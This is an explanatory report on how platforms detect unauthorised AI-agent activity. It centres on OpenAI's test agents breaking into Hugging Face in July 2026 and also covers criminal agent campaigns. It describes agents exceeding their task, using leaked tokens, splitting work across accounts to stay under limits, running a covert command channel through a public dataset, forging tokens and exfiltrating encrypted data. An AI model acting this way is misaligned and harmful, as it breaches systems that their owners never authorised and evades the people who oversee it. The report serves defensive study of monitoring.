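# Detecting unauthorised activity by autonomous AI agents on third-party platforms

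## How platforms watch for misuse, and what an AI agent changes

As early as 13 May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI took over two users' accounts on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and datasets, and sent oddly formatted files to its servers, according to researchers who spoke to Reuters for The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI's technical report describes a smaller event that day, in which an agent found a Hugging Face token (a string that gives access to an account without a password) exposed on the public internet and used it to look for a file. The uploads came to light only months later, when an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found traces of them. Neither he nor the others who reviewed the traces saw evidence of an actual breach that day.

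An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. Hugging Face was in this case a third-party platform, meaning an online service that neither the agent's developer nor its user runs. Activity there is unauthorised if the owner of the platform or of the account has not permitted it, whether or not anyone told the agent to do it. Such episodes turned out to be common in 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Platforms have watched for intruders for as long as they have had accounts, yet many of them learned of these episodes late or from somebody else.

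### What a platform watches

Engineers designed most of the usual checks on the assumption that the user is a person who has a password, uses a couple of devices and needs to sleep.

The login check compares what a visitor presents (a password, a code from a phone) with what the platform has on file. A match shows that the visitor holds the secret. The platform assumes that the visitor is also the owner, which is a weak assumption for tokens. Programs log in with tokens, which normally work without a phone code because nobody is there to type one. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, notes in its analysis of the Hugging Face breach that someone else can present any credential that persists and travels. Finding such credentials takes little skill. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* describes how researchers at Lasso Security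 found at least 1,500 tokens by running text searches on Hugging Face. With a standard query, they then learned whether each token still worked, who owned it, the owner's email address and what it permitted.

Platforms also keep a history of the devices and network addresses each account logs in from. A login from Lagos an hour after one from Oslo is suspicious because nobody can travel that far in an hour. The same test is close to useless for a token, since its rightful owner may well run a script on a rented server in another country.

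Rate limits cap the number of requests that an account or IP address may make in a given period. People click slowly, so anyone sending requests much faster is probably running a script. But any limit loose enough for ordinary users will also allow six requests made with somebody else's token, because it only counts requests.

CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles on sign-up pages, rest on the idea that people can solve them easily and machines can't. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of links that the agents left on the public web, lists the agents' attempts to build CAPTCHA solvers to sign up for accounts. But a platform usually shows the puzzle at sign-up or login, and an agent with a working token can skip both pages, so it doesn't need a solver.

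A more ambitious method is the behavioural baseline, in which the platform records what is normal for each account and scores new activity by its distance from that. In the simplest version the score is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is today's count of some action, μ the account's average and σ its standard deviation. Suppose an account averages two uploads a day with a standard deviation of one. Twelve uploads in a day would score 10 and four would score 2, so a platform that flags scores above 4 would flag only the twelve. Real systems combine many such measures, including the hour, the type of file and the part of the site. This works only if the account's owner has habits and the platform has enough history to learn them, and a dormant account has almost no history. Accounts that belong to programs have a different problem, because anyone who steals such an account's secret can mix their activity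 in with the program's usual operations, according to Microsoft documentation cited in Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026).

Platforms also scan uploaded content for malware and, on code hosts, for secrets that users have published by mistake. GitHub, the largest code host, searches the full history of a repository (a project's folder of files), including its side branches, as well as comments and discussions, and raises an alert when it finds a credential. This scanning relies on the dangerous material having a recognisable form, which it often lacks. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a settings file that the coding agent Claude Code writes, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, so they can miss a password that someone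 typed into a command, because it looks like any other word.

User reports fill some of the gaps, but only if someone is looking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after the July intrusion, asks users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but an owner who last logged in two years ago won't do that. Abandoned sites have a similar problem because few people are there to notice misuse. Researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, among other places.

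Alerts from these checks go into a queue, where staff sort them by severity and decide which are real. Most are false alarms, because misuse is such a small share of all activity. At Hugging Face, a language model did the first sorting, and the company says it found the intrusion by correlating several signals. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. A queue works if the person misusing the platform is slow enough that they haven't finished when an analyst reaches the alert.

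### How an agent reaches a platform

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that extracts commands from the text, runs them and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. This repeats until the model stops issuing commands or the program ends the loop. OpenAI's training and test environments could give an agent a shell (a command line), the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages.

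An agent's activity looks different to the platform depending on the tool it uses. An agent with a browser loads pages, clicks and fills in forms, which produces a web session much like a person's. Through an API, the interface a platform provides for programs, the agent sends only requests with a token attached, so there is no mouse movement or typing rhythm to examine. On the command line, it runs the same tools that developers routinely use. An agent can also send requests through someone else's service. OpenAI's report describes agents that had a public screenshot service open a page containing their code, so that the requests came from that service's browser.

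*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a GitGuardian test of how well an AI agent can find leaked credentials with ordinary tools. Researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in old revisions and on side branches, and gave the agent no dedicated secret scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine using git and grep, the standard programs for managing versions of code and searching text. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a security review of the repository and didn't mention credentials. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test shows only that an agent can find them.

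None of those commands is new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* locates the novelty in the operator's speed and autonomy rather than its techniques, which seems right as far as technique goes. But the change matters more for detection than this suggests. Several of the checks above distinguish people from machines, on the assumption that a machine using a person's account is malicious. People now delegate tasks to machines, so detecting a machine no longer settles whether it is authorised to be there.

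### Four ways an agent can come to be there

Permission to use an account on a platform comes from both the account's owner and the platform. In the simplest case, the agent has permission from both. Some platforms exist only for agents, such as Moltbook, which Microsoft (2026) describes in its guidance on running the agent OpenClaw safely. Agents log in, read and post there through APIs. Microsoft also warns that OpenClaw inherits whatever identities and access its user's machine has, so a permitted agent can still reach more than its user intended.

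An agent may also have its user's permission but not the platform's. For example, a user might ask an assistant to buy concert tickets from a shop whose terms forbid automated purchases. The password is correct and the account owner approves, so only the shop objects. Little has been published about this case. The closest parallels come from workplaces, where the employer is in the platform's position. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that some assistants got around their companies' protections.

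When a developer's agent exceeds its task, neither the account's owner nor the platform has agreed to what it does. This happened on 13 May, when the agent with the exposed token needed a protein database file to finish a training exercise. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models entered real systems without authorisation during research or testing, and nobody had ordered the models to do so. Tom's Guide separates OpenAI's agents, which worked around restrictions, from those of the other three companies, whose test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. One of Anthropic's models was targeting a fictional company whose name matched a real company's live domain. A Google model got into the systems of three real companies using public information and guessed credentials.

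Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) documents attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework that gives language models a set of intrusion tools, to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in to other services. In one intrusion, the agent was pulling data out of Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys, five minutes after it started searching. When a batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. This is a single observed case and not an average, but a review queue that takes an hour would have been far too slow to catch the intrusion before data was taken.

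A platform may not be able to tell these cases apart from its logs. When Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, it did not know whose model was behind it, and it reported the matter to law enforcement as it would any attack. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. What the platform can usefully do next depends on attribution, which means establishing which agent and which developer or operator were behind an act. A developer can halt its own agent and check what else it accessed, but a criminal will do neither, so the platform has to cut off access and search its own records. If the agent is a customer's ticket-buying assistant, warning the customer may be enough.

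### Three lags on one timeline

"Late" can mean several things, which the following example illustrates with invented dates. Suppose a developer's agent misuses an account on a code host.

| Date | Event | Who can observe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | The agent uploads a file with an exposed token | The platform, in its logs; the developer, in its records of the agent; anyone who visits, if the file is public |
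| 5 March | An automatic check raises an alert, which joins the queue | The platform |
| 9 March | An analyst opens the alert and recognises the upload as unauthorised | The platform |
| 10 March | The platform cancels the token, and the agent's next request fails | The platform; the developer, in its records |
| 16 March | The developer's staff come across the upload | The developer |
| 30 March | The developer writes to the platform | Both |

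Detection lag is the time from the first unauthorised act to the moment someone recognises it as unauthorised, here seven days. The alert on 5 March does not end it, because nobody had yet looked at the alert. Three of the seven days passed before the alert and four while it was in the queue. A better detector would shorten the wait for an alert, while more staff or faster sorting would shorten the time in the queue. Response lag is the time from recognition to the moment the activity stops, here one day. Notification lag is the time from the developer's discovery to the moment the affected organisation hears of it, here 14 days.

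If the platform had missed the upload, the developer's staff would have been the first to detect it, on 16 March. The developer could then have stopped its agent at once, but the token would have kept working for anyone else who found it until the platform or the account's owner learned of the problem. A slow notification can therefore leave the account exposed after the agent has stopped. The table does not include the account's owner, who depends on one of the two companies to write to them unless they happen to notice the file.

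The platform cannot work out the notification lag by itself, because it learns the 16 March date only if the developer discloses it. More generally, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, the target of an outside agent sees only what happened on its own systems, and the agent's operator holds the fuller record. That record is the transcript, which contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. Outsiders need an invitation to see it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, involved a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research.

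A company can keep logs of what its AI agents do without having read them. OpenAI is going through roughly 50 petabytes of data to establish what its models did, which it has said could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*: "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this." That is slightly unfair, because by OpenAI's own account a monitoring tool raised an alert about its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff on call investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

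## Why monitoring tuned to people misses agents

A platform has less information than OpenAI's on-call staff had, and it will probably miss most agents. A working token gets the agent past the login check. Spreading the work over many accounts keeps each one under the platform's limits, and requests sent from a cloud provider look like legitimate automation. Delays that make a person give up don't stop a program. The few real alerts are mixed in with thousands of false ones, and the agent has finished by the time somebody opens the right one.

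Most of this holds up, but some of it is weaker than it sounds, and agents behave in ways that should make them easier to detect than people.

### Valid credentials

NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that static API keys, which stay the same until somebody replaces them, and long-lived tokens do not prove who is presenting them, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Google's researchers found a server where someone was managing more than 23,800 harvested secrets, with a dashboard that checked them in real time. Failed logins are among the oldest warning signs a platform has, but an attacker who has already discarded the dead keys will cause few of them during the attack itself.

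An agent with valid credentials can still be noticed, but how long that takes varies widely among known cases. In one that METR reported, an attacker found an exposed dashboard for controlling an agent, prompted the agent to reveal the key it used to pay for its language model, and used that key for about three weeks. METR valued the model credits at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes another case, in which a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models, but someone revoked the credentials after only about 24 hours.

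Neither attacker was subtle. A bill is about the most visible trace misuse can leave, yet one of them continued for three weeks, possibly because an organisation that normally runs large, irregular jobs has a baseline that can hide a lot of extra spending.

Sally Vincent of Exabeam, which sells monitoring software, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* that unfamiliar tools, unusual data access and changes in volume can expose an attack even when the credentials are valid. She is right that the login is only one place to look, but an agent that uses a token to read one file may never depart from the account's baseline.

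### Splitting the work

If an operation splits R requests a day equally among n accounts, each account makes R/n requests a day. A daily limit of L requests per account therefore never triggers if n is larger than R/L.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, 14 accounts and roughly 700 agents. That is about 3,900 actions a day, an average of about 280 per account or under six per agent. A limit of 1,000 actions a day per account would stop a single account from doing all the work, but four accounts could do it without reaching the limit. A limit low enough to catch six actions a day would lock out ordinary users within minutes of logging in.

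The equal split is not a very likely assumption. If one of the 14 accounts had done half the work, it would have made nearly 2,000 requests a day, seven times its equal share, and the limit of 1,000 would have caught it. The figure of six actions a day for 700 agents also assumes that each agent has its own account or address. Platforms count accounts and addresses, so a rate limiter would treat 700 agents sharing 14 accounts as 14 accounts. Obtaining more accounts or addresses takes effort. OpenAI's agents were evidently trying to get more accounts, since they tried to build CAPTCHA solvers for sign-up pages.

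Splitting the work across accounts makes rate limits less useful, but they would not have been very useful here anyway. Many limits are meant to stop floods of traffic, and 3,900 actions a day is fewer than three a minute. A single account doing all of them at a steady pace would never reach a limit of 60 requests a minute. Agents work in bursts, so some minutes would have been much busier, but 17,600 actions is not a lot of traffic for a large website.

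A platform can detect activity split across accounts by counting something the accounts have in common. Fourteen accounts that each make 280 requests look unremarkable individually, but if all 14 request the same obscure file in the same hour, a count of requests per file will show it. This works only if the platform already keeps that count and the agents' tasks overlap.

### Cloud addresses

A platform that treated any login from a rented server as suspicious would also flag backup jobs, build systems and customers' own scripts, which run on rented servers too, often at the same few cloud companies. Blocking those companies' addresses would cut off all of that activity. Blocking single addresses does less damage, but an attacker can switch to another one in seconds.

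Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a case from the second quarter of that year that was worse for the defender. Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, found that an attacker with apparently financial motives had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files that served as playbooks to plan, build and run a mass credential harvest in less than six hours, compromising thousands of third-party credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed faults and switched addresses without a person stepping in.

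The requests came from the victim's own cloud addresses, so to the organisations receiving them they appeared to come from a real company, possibly one that some of them did business with. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a related trick that gets around AI companies' monitoring. Google suspects that a group it links to China installed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in other organisations' cloud systems. Companies that sell access to models through an API can watch for malicious prompts, but they never see prompts sent to a model on a hijacked server.

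Attackers don't always take this much trouble. The security company GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract and record attacks, had been tracking one address since early July 2026 for attacks on equipment from several manufacturers. Its user was still using it on 31 August, when they started a campaign against hundreds of organisations. The agents downloaded some of their tools onto victims' machines from that address, so a victim that blocked it would at least have stopped those downloads. But blocking it would not have stopped the attacks that came through a second address.

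### Limits that rely on impatience

Some protections work mainly by frustrating people until they give up. A site might lock an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, which still allows 20 guesses an hour. Most people stop after a round or two, but a program that keeps going can make 480 guesses a day and try the 1,000 most common passwords in a little over two days. It has almost no chance of guessing a long random token, because there are far too many possibilities to try at that rate.

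Persistence overcomes a delay only when there is something to find after the wait. It also helps when an attacker can learn from a failure. In the campaign that GreyNoise tracked, for example, the agents found and fixed a bug in their own attack and went on collecting credentials. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* examined files that the same campaign's operator had left exposed, and found a cycle in which failures led to analysis, then to changes in the code, then to another wave of attempts. A person can do this too, but the work is tedious, and human attackers with a long list of targets would probably move on to an easier one.

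Other obstacles don't depend on patience. In at least one instance in this campaign, the attack failed against a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the server. Early in the operation, according to GreyNoise's timeline, the attacker's software stopped to ask for permission to continue, so a person's patience still mattered for part of it. A delay can also be useful even if it deters nobody. If guessing takes two days instead of two minutes, the platform has two days to notice, provided somebody looks at the alerts.

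### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a platform handles 5,000,000 sessions a day, of which 500, or 1 in 10,000, are unauthorised. Its detector catches 99% of the unauthorised sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, and the catch rate is probably generous.

The detector raises 495 true alerts, which is 99% of 500. It also raises about 25,000 false ones, which is 0.5% of the 4,999,500 legitimate sessions. Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of unauthorised sessions that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

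bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Half the alerts are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at f = bt / (1 − b). With the numbers above, that is 0.0001 × 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 1 in 10,000. A detector that catches nearly everything therefore needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate for half its alerts to be real. The table shows the resulting workload if each alert takes two minutes to check.

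| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | about 25,000 | 1.9% | 850 hours |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 5,000 | 9% | 183 hours |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 500 | 50% | 33 hours |

The workload in the top row would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts, while the bottom row would require about four. Improving the catch rate makes almost no difference by comparison, since a perfect detector would find only five more sessions a day.

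One way to reach the lower rows of the table is to require two different signals before raising an alert. If two detectors each have the figures above and their errors are independent, only 0.5% of 0.5% of legitimate sessions trigger both, or about 125 a day. The pair still catches 98% of the unauthorised sessions, or 490, so about 80% of alerts are real. This is presumably part of why correlating several signals worked for Hugging Face. But the errors often won't be independent. A customer who sets up a new script on a rented server will show a new address and a change in the timing and volume of activity on the same day, for one innocent reason. This will happen more often as more people hand their work to agents.

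The calculation also treats the 500 sessions as unrelated, which makes the problem look harder than it may be. If all 500 belong to one campaign, the platform only has to recognise a few of them. A team that checks 1,000 of the 25,000 alerts at random will open about 19 real ones, which should be enough to start an investigation. If the sessions are 500 separate incidents, the same team will miss nearly all of them. False alarms therefore hide an operation like the one in July, with many agents doing related work, less well than they hide a single agent using a single token. This depends on reviewers recognising a real alert when they open it, and the example of OpenAI's on-call staff shows that they can fail to do so even with good information.

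AI also gives people more material to check. On 21 October 2026, official patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online, and none of them worked. Help Net Security reports that Google complained about AI-written exploits of this kind, which security researchers had to check one at a time. That work took up the time of the same sort of people who review alerts.

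A platform can use a language model for the first round of sorting, as Hugging Face did. That should make the 850 hours manageable, but attackers have started to write text aimed at these models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google found malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The requests were probably there to make a model scanning the file refuse to process the text, and so skip the malicious code underneath.

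### Minutes against hours

According to GreyNoise, the campaign that began on 31 August targeted PaperCut, a program that organisations run on their own servers to manage printing. At 14:44 UTC the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, created a workspace and downloaded PaperCut's security advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the fix. By comparing the two versions, the attacker could see what the fix had changed, and so where the flaws were. The attacker also built a practice network to test the exploits. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker was running commands on a real server in Australia.

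The main campaign started at 08:30 the next morning. The attacker used hundreds of agents running a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers, and GreyNoise could identify 395 of the organisations that ran them.

The attacker tried to use a compromised server to become domain administrator, with control over every user and computer on a Windows network. At one American high school, this took seven minutes from the first access. Even an alert raised the moment the agents got in would have helped only if somebody had read it and disconnected the server within those seven minutes, and very few schools have anyone who could do that.

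Seven minutes is close to the fastest case, though. The attacker became domain administrator at only 12 victims, and GreyNoise gives a range of 5 to 144 minutes for how long that took. At some of the others, the attacker got in and then did nothing for days. A review after an hour would have come far too late at the school, but in time in the slowest case. At most victims, a review the next day would have come before the attacker took over the network, although often too late to protect the passwords. The agents harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, sometimes within a minute of getting in.

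The campaign is also an imperfect guide to third-party platforms. The agents got in through a flaw in software on the victims' own machines, without logging in to anybody's account, so the case is evidence of how fast agents can move once inside, but not much evidence of how well account monitoring would have worked. The victims also had a chance to protect themselves before the mass attack, because PaperCut had published its advisory five days earlier, on 27 August.

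Google's credential harvest took longer, at just under six hours. That includes planning the operation and building the software, but not the original break-in to the cloud infrastructure. An attacker who started at midnight could have finished before most of the people who might have stopped the attack arrived at work. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told SiliconANGLE that he expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

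Good figures for the speed of review are harder to find. People took 24 hours in one case and three weeks in the other to shut off stolen keys, both far longer than the harvest took. But these are only two cases, and in both the owner was paying for the misuse and so had a strong reason to act. It seems safe to say that ordinary review takes hours at best and that the fastest agents need minutes.

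Some claims about agents' speed apply to only part of an attack. The security team Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed an agent through the messaging app Telegram. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42 as saying that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". But according to Unit 42's own summary, the confirmed damage came from the part that the attacker did by hand, so choosing targets got much faster while the break-ins still went at a person's pace.

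That pace may not last. In September, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. By November, it had found a system called exploit_agent that compares versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement.

### The case that agents are easier to catch

Google's November report says the attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", as quoted by Help Net Security, and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google has written detection rules for one of them, ARTEX, based on behaviour and volume. Human attackers also leave traces when they rush, but these tools work fast against every target and tend to leave the same traces each time.

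Agents also make mistakes. The PaperCut attacker gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia, but by GreyNoise's count 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who had to check everything the company's model Claude told them, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Trying one of those credentials would have produced a failed login on the target's systems, which is the kind of event that monitoring tuned to people does catch.

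However, much of the evidence of carelessness comes from the attackers' own machines. Blackpoint traced the PaperCut campaign to a server where the operator had left the project's files open to anyone, including notes of completed work, obstacles and ideas to try next. Google found exploit_agent on one exposed server and the 23,800 harvested secrets on another. These discoveries help researchers who search the internet for such servers, but not a platform watching its own logs. The sample is also biased towards sloppy attackers, because careful ones would be much less likely to appear in a report.

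Noisy activity is also easier to detect with a view across many organisations. Somebody who could see all 440 break-ins would have noticed the pattern almost at once, but each victim saw only its own share, which may have been over in minutes. The difficulty is the same as when work is split across accounts, except that here it is split across organisations, and no single organisation can add up the counts. GreyNoise could see more than any of the victims could, and it worked around the clock with incident-response companies to notify them.

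The traces may also become harder to detect. Detection rules for ARTEX will work only while attackers use it in a recognisable form. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these frameworks already have language models write new attack code for each use, which makes the code harder to recognise from an earlier attack. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

All of these were attackers trying to hit as many targets as possible, which creates a lot of unusual activity. A developer's agent that exceeds its task may have no reason to act on that scale. The agent that used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May was looking for a single file, and a platform would have had very little unusual activity to detect.

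## What the Hugging Face intrusion looked like from the platform's side

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July left far more to detect. 17,613 of their actions were recovered, according to an animated replay that Hugging Face made from its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company published the timeline on 27 July, after a short disclosure on 16 July. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face believes they guessed that the platform hosted the test's solutions and broke in to get them.

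Hugging Face now knows more about the intrusion than it could see at the time. According to extracts in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reconstructed the record partly from its own logs and partly from logs the agents had left on another company's servers. It obtained the agents' logs only while it was fighting off the agents.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, mentions runtime analysis, which watches running programs, and the SIEM, which gathers logs from across a company. The summary doesn't match these signals to stages of the attack, but the traces give some idea of which tools could have fired when. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week".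 If so, staff probably didn't recognise it before Monday 13 July, and the agents could act over the weekend without staff intervening.

### From exposed tokens to a server's secrets

The first recovered action dates from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July. By 04:01 the agents had full control of a testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left on the public internet without a login. This became their base for the rest of the campaign. The application had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal servers, so Hugging Face probably saw very few of the 3,779 actions it has since recovered from that day.

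On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then shared the tokens with the other agents, according to OpenAI. The weakness at this stage was that people had left credentials in public. Hugging Face's logs would have shown valid requests made with valid tokens. Another agent used exposed tokens to create a new repository, but customers also do this routinely, so an alert at this point seems unlikely. If one agent tested all 14 tokens from one address, a count of accounts per address might have revealed the testing, but that is a guess about how the agent connected.

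The next stage exploited Hugging Face's dataset previews. The site displays the first rows of a dataset on a web page, so its servers have to open files that strangers upload. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset with settings that pointed to files on the server itself. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses such settings could point to, but not which local files, so the server returned the contents of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

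This kind of weakness, called file disclosure, is hard for runtime analysis to catch because the server runs no unfamiliar program. It opens a file and displays the contents, as it does for every other dataset. The traces were the crafted dataset and a preview that contained secrets. To catch the preview, Hugging Face would have had to inspect what its own servers were sending out. Agents in other test runs then used the same technique, so the platform had more than one chance to notice.

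Later that day, the agents moved on to template injection, which exploits servers that treat part of a user's input as instructions. This let them run their own commands on the workers, the programs that prepare datasets for display. Runtime analysis is much more likely to have raised an alert at this stage, because preparing a dataset doesn't require exploring the machine the worker runs on.

### A public dataset as a command channel

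An agent then installed a small script on the compromised workers so that the agents could keep sending commands. Every five seconds, the script fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents never had to contact the workers directly. This worked because production workers could read from and write to public parts of the site with few restrictions.

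A worker polling every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, almost as many as there are actions in the entire reconstruction, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. The polling could still have been hard to spot, because a lot of legitimate software also checks for updates at fixed intervals, and these requests went from Hugging Face's own servers to its own website. A rule that flags traffic to suspicious domains would have missed them.

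The uploads were probably the better clue, because a worker normally reads datasets and has little reason to write to a user's public one. These workers uploaded temporary cloud credentials and details of themselves and their network, and anyone who opened the dataset could have seen the files.

### Wider access in under 13 hours

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, which are groups of servers managed by a program called Kubernetes. The agents moved through them mostly by using credentials that gave too much access. By 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, they had created a program with access to the entire server it ran on, and they then set up copies on eleven servers. At 21:23 they added a compromised server to the company's private network, using a key they had found during the intrusion. At 22:43 they used a stolen system credential to gain administrator rights in several clusters.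 According to noze, the account behind that credential had those rights only because of a configuration mistake.

The agents also recovered the key that Hugging Face used to sign its identity tokens. With it, they could forge tokens that would pass the login check because the signatures were genuine. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator and server-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

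These steps left some of the strongest traces of the intrusion. Few programs need access to an entire server, and few service accounts suddenly list every cluster they can reach (about 54 in this case). An alert on either would raise far fewer false alarms than an alert on a user's token. Joining the private network left a less clear trace. The agents joined it on Sunday from their outside base and could reach 181 devices, but they used a key meant for automated build jobs, whose machines presumably join and leave all the time.

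### Copying the data and cutting off the agents

Early on Sunday, an agent downloaded a 16 MB private archive belonging to CyberGym, a related set of security challenges. It encrypted the archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. A scanner that compares uploads with known files would have found no match, because each encrypted part looks like random data. It would also be hard to tell from the files alone whether somebody was stealing data or backing up their own.

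Another agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account. People routinely download models of many gigabytes from the site, so a limit on download volume would have been little help. A more specific check might have detected the download, such as one that flags requests from a cloud provider's address that use a token for an internal service to fetch a customer's private file.

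By Monday the agents had access to Hugging Face's source code. They altered a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and got the company's automated build system to run a test that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change or released software containing it. The agents had also gained access to the company's internal messaging platform, which staff would normally use to coordinate a response.

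The security team cut off network access on Monday, and the last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC. Staff rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and fixed both flaws in dataset processing. They also blocked workers from reaching the cloud service that had been issuing temporary credentials, and tightened the rules on which programs could run in the clusters. The company hired outside forensic specialists.

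If staff recognised the intrusion on Monday, the detection lag was between two and about three and a half days, counting from the first use of the 14 tokens on 10 July, and the response lag was at most 14 hours. Both figures depend on taking "earlier this week" literally. They suggest that Hugging Face took much longer to notice the intrusion than to act on it.

### Accounts at other services

Attackers often store stolen data, tools or messages in an ordinary-looking account or file for later use, which is called staging. The agents did this at several services unconnected with the test. From 9 to 13 July they used somebody's account at Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that hosts software packages. They had found the account's credential publicly available, and they used the account to store more credentials, responses from Hugging Face's systems and attack files. OpenAI found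 no evidence of harm to the company beyond the use of that account.

To Organization 1, the activity looked like a customer with a valid credential uploading files, which is what the service is for. The account's owner could have noticed unfamiliar files, but only by checking the account. The Modal customer whose application the agents used as a base might have seen unexpected commands or outgoing traffic. Modal told OpenAI that nobody had compromised its platform or the barriers between customers, so it may have had no reason to investigate.

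The agents also passed messages through websites that let developers capture and inspect test requests. They used more than a hundred addresses on these sites, each only once, so blocking an address after it was used would have achieved nothing. They put some of their tools on text-sharing sites and relayed traffic through an application that someone had left open on Hugging Face. noze points out that sites like these have excellent reputations, so a blocklist of known bad domains is useless against them.

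Other people could see part of the staging. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is based on more than 500 files that the AI security company collected from two public Hugging Face repositories. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the agents uploaded them between 17:01 UTC on Saturday and 01:38 on Sunday. All three of the Saturday evening steps for which noze gives exact times fall within that period. The files included largely intact stolen material and four programs for sending commands to compromised machines.

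The stolen files were therefore public while the agents were still extending their access. But Hugging Face hosts a huge number of public files, and two repositories are much easier to find once you know that something has happened.

### Whether the alerts or the escalation failed

Commentators disagree about what went wrong at Hugging Face. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, wrote before the timeline came out that correlation had caught the intrusion, because each anomaly on its own was noise. noze read the timeline and concluded that correlation had been missing. SANS, a security training organisation, describes early probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. TryHackMe, a training site that has built a forensics exercise around the incident, says the system connected the signals but failed to raise the alert's severity or call the people on duty. TechTrenches' *The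 Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives the same account.

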